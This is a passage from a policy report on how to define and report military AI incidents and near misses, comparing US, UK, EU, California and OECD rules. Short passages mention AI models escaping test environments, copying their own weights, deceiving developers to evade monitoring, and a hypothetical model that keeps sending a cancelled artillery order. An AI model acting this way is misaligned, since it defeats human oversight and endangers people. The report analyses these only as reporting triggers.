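Designers can program in advance how a drone responds to a lost radio link. The battalion's surveillance drone might wait 30 seconds for a signal, climb to 350 metres, fly back to base and land. For those few minutes the crew can't direct or stop it, so they have lost control in the ordinary sense, even though the drone is doing exactly what officials approved.

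A flight home like this could count as a failure under the directive's definition if the drone were armed, because remote control is an intended function and the drone had lost it. It would normally not be an incident under the House's May criteria, because the drone stays inside the approved limits and endangers nobody. The June text is less clear, because a drone that never receives an order may count as failing to respond to it.

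The better rule would require an incident report when a machine departs from its plan or the plan turns out to be dangerous, such as a route home that crosses the path of helicopters, but not for every planned return. Links may fail often, and a report each time would bury the important ones. Units should still count the routine returns, because thirty in a month over the same valley could mean that an enemy has installed a jammer there.

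A weakness of this rule is that officials can approve a bad plan. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes an unconfirmed report from June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled drones to attack without a human in the loop. According to a Ukrainian drone developer, the drones were cut off from their communications link and then found and attacked targets themselves, killing Russian soldiers. If that was the plan, nothing malfunctioned, and under the House text there would be an incident only if the drones harmed, or could foreseeably have harmed, someone they were not meant to harm. The HALO Act is stricter because it prohibits a weapon that has lost contact from choosing new targets, whatever its designers planned.

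A drone may also have no link to an operator. The same article describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. It apparently had no antenna for receiving commands, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. People give up control of such a drone when they launch it. A duty to report failed commands would never apply to it, because nobody can send it commands.

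Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jammed communications the strongest case for autonomy in weapons, since a weapon that needs constant contact with its operator may be useless against an enemy who can jam the signal. It adds that the risk of an unintended attack is also highest when communications are jammed, because no human can step in.

### Three American cases

Short accounts of three American cases circulate widely. This report has not checked their details against the services' own investigations, so each classification below is conditional. Anyone relying on these accounts should first make that check, especially for the causes.

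In September 2009, by the usual account, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it over Afghanistan. The Reaper is an armed drone that a crew can fly by satellite from another continent. The drone continued towards the country's northern border, and a US aircraft shot it down before it crossed. The crew's commands were undelivered if the satellite link had failed, or unexecuted if the link was working and the flight computer rejected them.

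The Reaper's planned response to losing its link also matters. A drone that has lost its link should not normally head for a foreign country, so the Reaper either had no suitable plan, did not follow the plan it had, or followed a wrong route that someone had loaded before take-off. In the last case, the drone would have worked as programmed, and the fault would lie in the preparation of the flight.

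In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight from a base in Maryland. The helicopter strayed towards Washington and entered restricted airspace before its operators regained control and landed it safely. The reported cause was a software fault that stopped the helicopter from following its lost-link plan.

If they are right, two events happened on the same flight. The broken link made new commands undeliverable, which the designers had expected and planned for. Then the helicopter failed to carry out instructions it had stored before take-off, so those commands went unexecuted. The software fault was more serious, because without it the helicopter would have dealt with the broken link as intended. If a report had given the cause only as "lost link", engineers would have examined the radio instead of the software.

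The drone-boat failures took place during US Navy tests in 2025. In one, off California, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. The press blamed a mix of software problems and human error.

The collision looks most like an unsent command, if nobody realised in time that the second boat would not avoid the first. If an operator did order it to stop, the log would show whether the order was undelivered, unexecuted or late. The towed boat fits the four events less well, because they describe what can go wrong between a human decision and a machine's response. That boat moved when nobody wanted it to, and the captain may have been in the water before anyone could send a command.

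### The House criteria applied to the cases

The table assumes that each machine counts as an AI system and that the accounts are accurate. The last two criteria appear only in the June text.

| House criterion | Reaper | Fire Scout | Drone boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended harm | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Outside guardrails or authorised parameters | Yes, if it left its approved route | Yes | Depends on the limits set for the tests |
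| Degraded mission performance | Yes | Doubtful on a test flight | Only if the tests were operationally representative |
| Potential for significant harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No response to a disengage command | Probably, if the crew sent one | Probably, if the crew sent one | Only if someone sent one |
| Concerns about control and autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Reaper's entry for harm is arguable because an American pilot destroyed the aircraft on purpose. On a narrow reading, the drone caused no unintended harm, because the pilot caused the loss and his commanders intended it. But they wanted the aircraft destroyed only because it was out of control. If the definition ignored that, the loss of a runaway drone would, oddly, count as harm if it crashed by itself but not if the Air Force had to shoot it down.

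The four criteria of May alone would have covered all three cases. The helicopter broke a limit, the boats did damage, and the Reaper ended its mission and could have caused much worse. The disengage criterion adds little here because each machine had also done something else reportable. It would matter more for a drone that circles for six minutes inside its permitted area before returning.

Whether the machines count as AI systems is harder to decide for the two aircraft than for the boats. People flew the Reaper, and the Fire Scout followed instructions written by people. A flight computer that estimates its own motion and plans a route probably meets the federal definition of AI, but a simple autopilot may not. If the 2009 and 2010 aircraft do not meet the definition, none of the six criteria applies to them. An operator watching an armed aircraft fly towards a border is unlikely to care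 how its software was written, which is a good argument for defining loss of control without requiring that the system be AI.

The other texts would cover these cases less well. The Senate repository covers lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. A Reaper whose crew choose every target probably fits neither category, even when it is out of control with missiles on board. Directive 3000.09 was issued after both incidents, but its limits on time and area would not have covered them, because neither aircraft was attacking anything. If the Fire Scout was unarmed, as it seems to have been, the directive would not have applied to it. The Fire Scout also returned undamaged, so a system that grades mishaps by injury and cost would have had little to record.

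## Near misses in military and aviation safety reporting

The US military already classifies its accidents, and its system works well when a machine injures someone or destroys something. It is much less useful when an AI system makes a dangerous mistake that causes no injury or damage, so AI incidents may need their own definition.

### How the military grades a mishap

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (Instruction 6055.07, 2011) defines a mishap as an unplanned event that injures someone, makes them ill or damages property. An event is not a mishap if it caused no such harm or if someone intended the outcome.

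The unit then assigns a class by injury or cost, whichever gives the higher class. The Naval Safety Command publishes the current thresholds, which took effect on 1 October 2019.

| Class | Property damage | Death or injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital as inpatients |
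| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | Injury that costs working time beyond the day or shift when it happened |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | Other recordable injury or illness |
| E | $1 to about $25,000 | Any other injury or damage |

Events in Classes A to C require a safety investigation. If a Class A or B event involved a weapon or other system, the office that manages that system must also analyse the hazards that contributed to the event.

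Cost is a poor measure of how dangerous a software fault is. If the base-defence gun shoots down a survey drone and nobody is hurt, the event is Class C if the drone is worth $70,000, Class D if it is worth $30,000 and Class E if it is worth $2,000, although the recognition error is the same. Chang, Garcia and Thompson make a similar complaint about aircraft in *U.S. Air Force Accident Classification and Monetary Valuation*. Repainting an F-35 stealth fighter could cost enough to put a minor incident in Class A or B, while a similar incident involving an older F-15 might be only Class E.

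The thresholds also change. Damage of $2.2 million that did not destroy an aircraft was Class A in 2018, when the class began at $2 million, but is Class B now. Before the change, the Air Force's safety chief, John Rauch, asked in Army Times' *DoD is rethinking what defines a major aviation accident* how anyone would compare fiscal 2020 with fiscal 2018.

For the gun, the friendly-fire rules matter more than the drone's price. Friendly fire includes mistakenly destroying American property while firing at what the crew think is a hostile force, even if nobody gets hurt. The instruction requires notification within 48 hours, a safety investigation and a legal investigation. A shot at a $2,000 survey drone would very probably count as friendly fire. But if the operator cancels a second before the gun fires, there is no damage and the mandatory procedure does not apply.

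Each service largely decides what happens next. The instruction directs the unit to "consider" treating the event as a near miss under its own service's guidance. It defines a near miss as an unwanted event that would have hurt someone, damaged property or caused a loss of resources "under slightly different circumstances". The cancelled shot easily fits this definition. The surveillance drone that found 11 vehicles where the previous version found 18 probably does not, unless a missed vehicle counts as a lost resource.

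The instruction also leaves a gap in combat, because it exempts damage that an enemy directly causes. If a drone's software fails to respond to a warning and flies the drone into enemy fire, the loss may be exempt even though the software was at fault.

The department is looking for ways to improve its near-miss reporting. It commissioned *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) from CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the government. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) consulted 13 experts from civilian industries and six who knew the services' own reporting systems. The services have separate systems for bird strikes, airdrop malfunctions and Navy cranes, among others. Reports of a fault in software that several services use could easily end up scattered across such systems.

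The study defines a near miss as an event that could have had serious consequences but had "few, if any". This is narrower than the instruction's definition because the potential harm must be serious, but it also allows for some actual harm. When the drone broke a soldier's wrist and narrowly missed her head, the event was a mishap under the instruction. It might also be a near miss under the study's definition, which seems right because the narrow miss is more important to learn from than the broken wrist.

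### Severity and probability

Engineers use a separate standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, to assess dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Under it, they judge how severe a mishap each hazard could cause and how likely that mishap is. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, lists a revision of the standard from September 2023.

The standard has four levels of severity:

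- catastrophic, which includes death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million;
- critical, which includes permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million;
- marginal, which includes an injury that costs a working day or a loss of at least $100,000;
- negligible, which covers anything less.

The probability levels are "frequent", "probable", "occasional", "remote" and "improbable", plus one for hazards that engineers have eliminated. A matrix reproduced in slides hosted by NDIA, a defence industry association, converts each pair of severity and probability levels into a high, serious, medium or low risk.

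The matrix would rate the gun's flawed recogniser as a high risk, the worst level, even if the gun had not yet had a mishap. The severity is catastrophic because falling wreckage can kill. In the invented figures used earlier, the recogniser caused harm about once in 20,000 passes by friendly drones. With ten passes a day, that is once every five and a half years, or three or four times in a 20-year service life. A mishap that will occur several times in an item's life is classed as "probable".

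The standard also lets engineers call a hazard eliminated only if the mishap can no longer happen. Safeguards that depend on people, such as training and warnings, don't meet that requirement. A cancel button can lower the gun's risk, but the hazard stays on the list.

The probability that a program will fail is hard to estimate, so the standard also includes a scale for how much control the software has. A recogniser that can fire the gun gets more scrutiny than one that only advises the crew.

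All of this helps people design and buy safer machines, but it doesn't require a crew to report an incident. The scales also measure only death, injury, environmental damage and financial loss. If software makes a battalion miss nine enemy vehicles, the mission may fail without causing any of these harms.

### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence has a rule specifically for military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. None of its chapters is about incidents or near misses, though the text may still define them. It directs defence organisations to adapt their existing safety processes rather than duplicate them, and it lists the general safety rules among its related policies.

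Those general rules cover more than the American instruction does. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 10* (2026) uses the term "safety occurrence" for accidents, incidents, near misses, unsafe acts and unsafe conditions. The flaw in the stored gun could therefore count as a safety occurrence before anyone installs the gun. The ministry's *JSP 375 Chapter 16* sets out how to report and investigate occurrences, and the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1410 Issue 12* advises organisations to report and investigate every air safety occurrence.

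A British crew could report a near miss with a helicopter without first deciding whether the computer involved was "artificial intelligence". But the error must still concern safety, so a drop in the number of vehicles a system finds might not qualify. The JSP 375 procedures also apply to people to whom the ministry owes a duty of care, which may exclude a farmer near an enemy position.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

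American civil aviation began collecting reports of near misses nationally after a crash that sharing an earlier near miss could have helped prevent. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

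The Aviation Safety Reporting System started in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send it confidential reports. The reports go to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can't fine anyone or suspend a licence. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, look for hazards, and alert organisations that can fix them.

ASMS Pro's *Near-Misses Lessons for Aviation Safety Managers* describes this as reporting "without fear of disciplinary action", which overstates the protection. The FAA can't use a report as evidence against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will normally waive the penalty if four conditions hold:

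- the person filed a report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years.

A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gets no waiver. If a report describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name still on it.

The House bill would give a soldier less protection. It would ban retaliation based on a report "alone", but the report would go to an official in the same department that employs and promotes the soldier. The military's mishap rules offer a closer parallel. If a witness speaks to a safety investigator under a promise of confidentiality, the department may use the statement only to prevent mishaps. Extending that promise to AI near misses would probably encourage more candour than the ban on retaliation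 would.

The aviation system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but nobody can calculate the risk of an accident from that number. People choose whether to report, several people may describe the same event, and a pilot who fears a penalty has an extra reason to file. Suppose crews make the same number of altitude errors in two consecutive years, but report 20% of them in the first year and 40% in the second, after a safety campaign. The number of reports would double. The reports are good evidence that a problem exists, and often of why it happened, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

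Calculating a rate requires a complete count and a measure of exposure, such as hours flown or ships in service. The Naval Safety Command (2026) gives both for serious mishaps. American submarines had one Class A mishap in fiscal 2026 as of 25 August, a rate of 1.71 per 100 submarines per year. The ten-year average is 0.70, so one mishap was enough to put the rate at more than twice the average. Safety staff also want data on near misses because serious mishaps are so few.

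### How close is close?

A near miss is partly a judgement about something that didn't happen. Calling the cancelled shot a near miss requires imagining a small change, that the operator reacted a second later. Calling a wrong label on a hay bale a near miss requires imagining a large one, that the analyst had gone home and the battalion had connected its artillery directly to the drone. The instruction's phrase "slightly different circumstances" gives no way to measure either change.

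Near misses between aircraft can be defined by distance, but the count depends on the limits chosen. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* cites National Transportation Safety Board figures on earlier encounters there between helicopters and commercial aircraft. Between October 2021 and December 2024, they came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times in 944,179 commercial operations, or about 16 times per thousand. When the board tightened the limits to 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, only 85 cases remained.

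The same flights produced about 390 close calls a month under the wider limits and about two under the tighter ones. The larger number was enough for an official to dismiss them as normal traffic, but someone could have investigated each case at two a month. A reporting rule needs such a limit, and whoever sets it largely decides how alarming the total looks.

Target recognition has no obvious equivalent of distance. One observer might ask how many seconds remained before the gun fired, another how many people had to approve the shot, and a third how many civilians were nearby. Careful observers could therefore disagree about the same event. An event may also look closer to disaster to observers who know that a similar one killed somebody.

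Human intervention also makes near misses harder to define. Conklin (2025), in *Near Misses*, a podcast episode on workplace safety, treats near-miss reports as a way to learn whether controls worked or luck prevented the harm. A listener asked in a comment whether a danger that the defences caught is a near miss or just a successful test of those defences. The question is reasonable, because if a battalion employs reviewers to reject bad suggestions, and a reviewer rejects one after following the normal checklist, the system has worked as intended.

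Whether a caught error counts as a near miss depends on whether the same check would catch the next one. A reviewer who notices a mistake because she happened to grow up in the village involved has prevented harm, but the battalion can't rely on her doing it again. The log may show the same cancelled suggestion whether she caught the error by luck or through a reliable check, so a report should record how the person found the error.

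Every copy of a recogniser also carries the same flaw, so the same error can occur many times. A thousand wrong labels on the same kind of roof may count as a thousand near misses or as one fault, and the number reported to Congress depends on how they are counted.

### A thousand target suggestions

Suppose targeting software gives a headquarters 1,000 suggestions in a month, and 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 48, and an audit at the end of the month finds the other two. Neither led to a strike, because bad weather had grounded the aircraft.

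The 50 errors had four causes. The software mistook farm sheds for launchers 25 times, misread shadows as vehicles 12 times, and swapped two digits in a map reference eight times. The reviewers' normal checks caught all 45 of those errors. The other five came from an old map that still showed a clinic as a military depot. The normal checks could not catch these because the reviewers were using the same map. Three of the five were caught only because an officer who had recently driven past the clinic happened to be in the room, and nobody caught the other two.

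| Rule | Reports | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report every error | 50 | The map fault makes up only a tenth of the reports |
| Report only errors that someone caught by chance | 3 | All the reports concern the map, but the two uncaught errors are missing |
| Report each underlying fault once | 4 | All the faults appear, but not how often or how narrowly each avoided harm |

If units must report every error, the receiving office gets 48 reports during the month and two more after the audit. Half involve sheds, so an analyst who ranked faults by frequency would start there, although the normal checks stopped every one of those errors. The overall figures would also be reassuring, because reviewers caught 96% of the errors. However, the planned checks caught none of the five errors from the map fault.

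Requiring reports only when someone catches an error by chance finds the most dangerous fault with the least paperwork. But this rule covers the case in which the officer recognised the clinic and misses the one in which weather stopped the strike, because nobody caught that error, even though luck played a larger part. A rule that required reports whenever chance prevented harm would cover all five cases. Reviewers would still have to admit that they had been lucky, which is harder than reporting that the software was wrong.

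Reporting each fault once gives engineers a list they can use, and the count stays stable as use grows. If the headquarters asked for 5,000 suggestions the next month and nothing else changed, there would be about 250 errors but still four faults. However, somebody must diagnose the errors first. A crew can't be expected to know whether the sheds and the shadows both result from a lack of rural images in the training data, which would reduce the count to three faults.

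The best arrangement would combine the rules. Reviewers would log every error with a few clicks and mark how they found it. The receiving office would then group the errors by likely cause and publish the number of faults, the number of errors behind each, and the number of suggestions checked. A fault that had got past the planned checks even once would go to the top of the list. This arrangement would require more work from the office but little from the reviewers.

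### Why people read near misses as successes

Even if the headquarters records all 50 errors, its staff may draw the wrong conclusion from them. In one experiment from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants read about a manager on an unmanned spacecraft project who had made some questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

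In another experiment, participants controlled a Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a dust storm might damage it. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although the stated risk of damage was the same. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses can make a risk feel smaller even when people still know its probability. Because the missions were imaginary, the size of the effect is less informative than its direction.

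Surviving several storms is evidence that storms are less dangerous than they look if the probability of harm is unknown. Participants in the experiment were told the probability, so past luck should have made little difference. In the field, people seldom know the true probability, and some confidence after many safe results is reasonable if whatever produced those results will still be there next time.

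Later research found that the effect could be reversed. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin compared two kinds of near miss in settings that included hurricanes and oil drilling. People took more risks after an escape they saw as a disaster that did not occur, but were more likely to protect themselves after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. A reporting form could apply this finding by including a question about what would have happened if nobody had noticed the error.

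Records from real airlines support the same finding. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. The study can't rule out every other explanation for the improvement, and all three papers share two authors, so they are not independent replications. Still, the airline data suggest that the finding is not limited to studies of imaginary spacecraft.

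When software suggests a wrong target and a reviewer deletes it in two seconds, there are few warning signs. No one is hurt, and the staff may come to trust the software more. If this research applies to targeting, crews are least likely to learn on their own from errors like this, which a mishap system ignores.

### Should the House bill cover near misses?

The House criterion covers harm that "could have resulted" under reasonably foreseeable circumstances. This is broader in one way than the military's existing definition of a near miss, which requires that only a slight difference separated the event from harm. If a slower reaction would have led to harm, the event could meet both tests. A helicopter that might use the same route next month is foreseeable, but its presence may be more than a slight difference. The House criterion is narrower in another way, because the potential harm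 must be significant, while the military instruction also includes minor damage such as a dented fender.

The strongest argument for including near misses is that a reporting system based on harm reveals problems too late. The Pentagon set up an Aviation Mishap Task Force in January 2026, after accidents had reached a six-year high in fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. Class A aircraft mishaps had already risen by 55% in four years, Defense One (2025) reported. The delay could be worse with AI, because the same software may spread to hundreds of units before it first injures anyone.

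The strongest argument against mandatory reporting is that nobody can apply it consistently. An officer who decides that harm was not reasonably foreseeable can rarely be proved wrong, while an honest officer who reports every doubtful case makes his unit look dangerous. Commanders who compare units by their totals would then reward those that report less. The aviation system gets its 100,000 reports from volunteers who report to a neutral recipient and gain something by filing, and a military order provides neither condition. More reports also might not help, since records of 15,214 close approaches near Washington did not prevent the collision.

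The Washington case seems a weaker objection than it first appears, because the failure there was a failure to act on the data. Inconsistent judgement is a real problem, but Congress could reduce it without excluding near misses. It could require a report when a person, a last-resort safeguard or chance alone stopped the use of force against a wrong target. A crew can usually tell from what they saw whether this happened. Less certain cases could go into a voluntary channel with the confidentiality that safety investigators already offer. Planned reviews that catch routine errors, like the 45 in the example, could go into a monthly count.

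The bill would also need to require some measure of how much the department uses AI. The annual report would give the number of incidents, but the department would not expressly have to say how many AI systems it used or for how long. If near misses rose from 40 in 2028 to 80 in 2029 while the use of AI tripled, the rate would have fallen by a third, but Congress would see only that the total had doubled.

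## Civilian definitions in the European Union, California and the OECD

Civilian authorities defined AI incidents before Congress considered how to define them for the Pentagon. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", and California requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". The OECD publishes non-binding definitions that governments borrow. All these definitions depend more on harm than the House criteria do, so they are easier to apply in a hospital or a bank than in an army.

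### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current list:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
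- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to read these words. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The examples in the final version may differ from those in the draft.

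The draft treats almost any fault as a malfunction, including a wrong classification, a marked drop in accuracy or downtime. The standard for performance is what the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) promised in the technical documentation. If the provider promised that the surveillance drone's software would find 18 of 20 vehicles and it found 11, the software malfunctioned. But nobody has to report a malfunction unless one of the four harms follows.

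The wording on causation is more useful to a military drafter. In one of the Commission's examples, software misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the reading, and the treatment harms the patient. The software indirectly caused the harm, because without its error the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred. The officer who fired on the farmer's lorry was in the doctor's position, so the words "directly or indirectly" would rule out the argument, still possible under the House bill, that only the officer caused the farmer's death. However, the draft excludes harm from unexpected user errors, so a provider might still blame an officer who had ignored a warning on the screen.

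The thresholds for seriousness vary by type of harm. Temporary impairment of a body function is enough, so the soldier's broken wrist would probably qualify. Damage to property is serious if the object can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Shooting down a $2,000 survey drone destroys all of its value, so the loss could count as serious harm, although the US military would put it in its lowest mishap class. Disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible, so a three-day power cut that ends without rebuilding or lasting loss falls outside that category, however many homes it affected.

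The rights category sets no threshold for seriousness, but the Commission would require a report only for significant interference with rights on a large scale, such as recruitment software that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity.

The draft's first stated aim is an early warning system, but it does not cover near misses, so the first warning comes after somebody has been hurt. The EU's directive on critical entities, such as power and water suppliers, is broader. It requires them to report within 24 hours any incident that could significantly disrupt an essential service.

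### Deadlines and starting dates

Article 73 sets the reporting periods. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident:

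| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning unlawful harm to people's shared interests across several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. An armed force could copy this notification rule. A crew under attack may need a software fix the same night, and sending a short notice and saving a copy of the faulty version would preserve the evidence without delaying the repair.

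Article 73 of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but the duty seems to cover no systems until 2 December 2027. It is limited to "high-risk" systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk without postponing Article 73 itself. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already on the market at those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

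The duty also excludes the civilian machines that most resemble military ones. Under the draft guidance, AI built into motor vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment falls outside Article 73 because other EU laws govern those products. The 2026 amendments added machinery to this group and required the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. A civilian version of the driverless supply truck would therefore fall outside Article 73.

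A separate duty already applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to European regulators. They argue that the Act made the event reportable but may not cover future ones. For example, a model that escaped its test environment but damaged nothing would have caused none of the four harms. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 partly fills the gap by asking for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights.

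### What the military exclusion removes

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The type of organisation makes no difference, so a contractor that flies a drone for an army is also exempt. The article also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the Union only for those purposes. This would cover a targeting program that runs in the United States and sends its results to a European headquarters.

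The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* justifies the AI Act's exclusion of military systems partly on the ground that international law is a more appropriate framework for defence. But international law has no general equivalent of a duty to report a software fault within 15 days, whatever its merits as a framework for the conduct of war.

The words "exclusively" and "in so far" decide what happens to a system with both military and civilian uses. Suppose the drone's manufacturer develops a version of its recognition software that detects people, and border police want it. Recital 24, which guides the reading of the Act but does not bind, leads to these results:

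| Situation | Military use | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells only to the army | Outside the Act | None |
| The army lends its copy to the police for a month | Outside | Covered, and the police must make sure the system complies |
| The company sells to both | Outside | Covered, and the company must comply |
| The army buys a product made for the police | Outside | Covered |

An incident involving a covered system is reportable only if the system's civilian use is also high-risk. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists eight sensitive areas, including border control, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Unlike counting sheep, detecting people at a border would very probably qualify as high-risk.

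The same software can therefore fall under Article 73 in civilian use but not in military use. If the army's copy fails to detect a soldier lying in grass and a vehicle injures the soldier, Article 73 does not require the manufacturer to report the incident, even if the police use the identical version. The first report could come months later, after the same fault has injured a civilian.

The article exempts some uses of AI systems that were not designed for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army's intelligence staff use an ordinary office chatbot, for example, their use is exempt. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page is therefore not quite accurate when it describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for such purposes. The Act also excludes national security but not public security, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security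 Exception* warns that the two are hard to separate in practice. A police unit that watches a crowd for terrorists could plausibly claim to be protecting either one.

The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A company that sells a powerful model throughout Europe keeps its duties for that model even if armies also use it. It is uncertain whether the company must report a death during an army's use of the model, since the system in which the model failed would be outside the Act.

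### California's critical safety incident

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The base-defence gun's recogniser would be far too small to qualify, but the large language model at the brigade headquarters might.

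The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Criterion | Is actual injury necessary? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorisation | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes, harm must result |
| The developer or user loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
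| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No, but the conduct must show a materially greater catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

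These criteria cover even minor injuries but set a high bar for everything else. A loss of control that bruised one person would count, because a bruise is a bodily injury. If an engineer copied the headquarters model to a laptop and resigned, the developer would have nothing to report to California until somebody was hurt. The Gillibrand bill would require a report of that theft within 72 hours. California's approach makes little sense for stolen weights, because the thief can use the model for years and the developer may never learn who was injured.

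Only the deception criterion works as an early warning, and it has three limits. The model must deceive the developer, so hiding its actions from army staff who keep their own logs would not be enough for the headquarters model to meet the criterion. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The deception must also show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, which would be hard to show from a single false log entry.

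The loss-of-control criterion would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which most people would call a loss of control, because nobody appears to have been physically injured. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the agents had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes, or if the damage had been catastrophic.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This risk triggers the shorter deadline only if the event already meets one of the four criteria. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

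### Does military work count in California?

SB 53 has no general exclusion for military customers. Suppose the headquarters model keeps sending a cancelled order to the artillery after staff tell it to stop, and a shell wounds a farmer. That looks like a loss of control that caused bodily injury, which the developer would have 15 days to report to a civilian office in California.

Several provisions make such a report unlikely. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and a contract for classified work would almost certainly forbid the developer to describe the event to a state official. Federal secrecy law would forbid it too. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which narrows the two criteria that depend on that term. The developer might also never hear about the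 farmer if the system ran on a classified network.

So California's definition covers military work mainly when the work is not secret and somebody has been hurt. It more easily covers incidents in the developer's own laboratory. If a new version of the model deceived its developer during training, the definition could apply even if the Pentagon had ordered that version, as long as the resulting risk was not confined to lawful federal use.

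### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD set out its definitions in a May 2024 paper, which the Commission's draft quotes. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A "serious AI incident" has a higher threshold, with death replacing injury and "serious and irreversible" disruption replacing disruption. Its wording is so close to the EU's that *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) compares the two texts side by side. That paper identifies as a central problem that the threshold is hard to judge uniformly, and the OECD's wording has the same problem.

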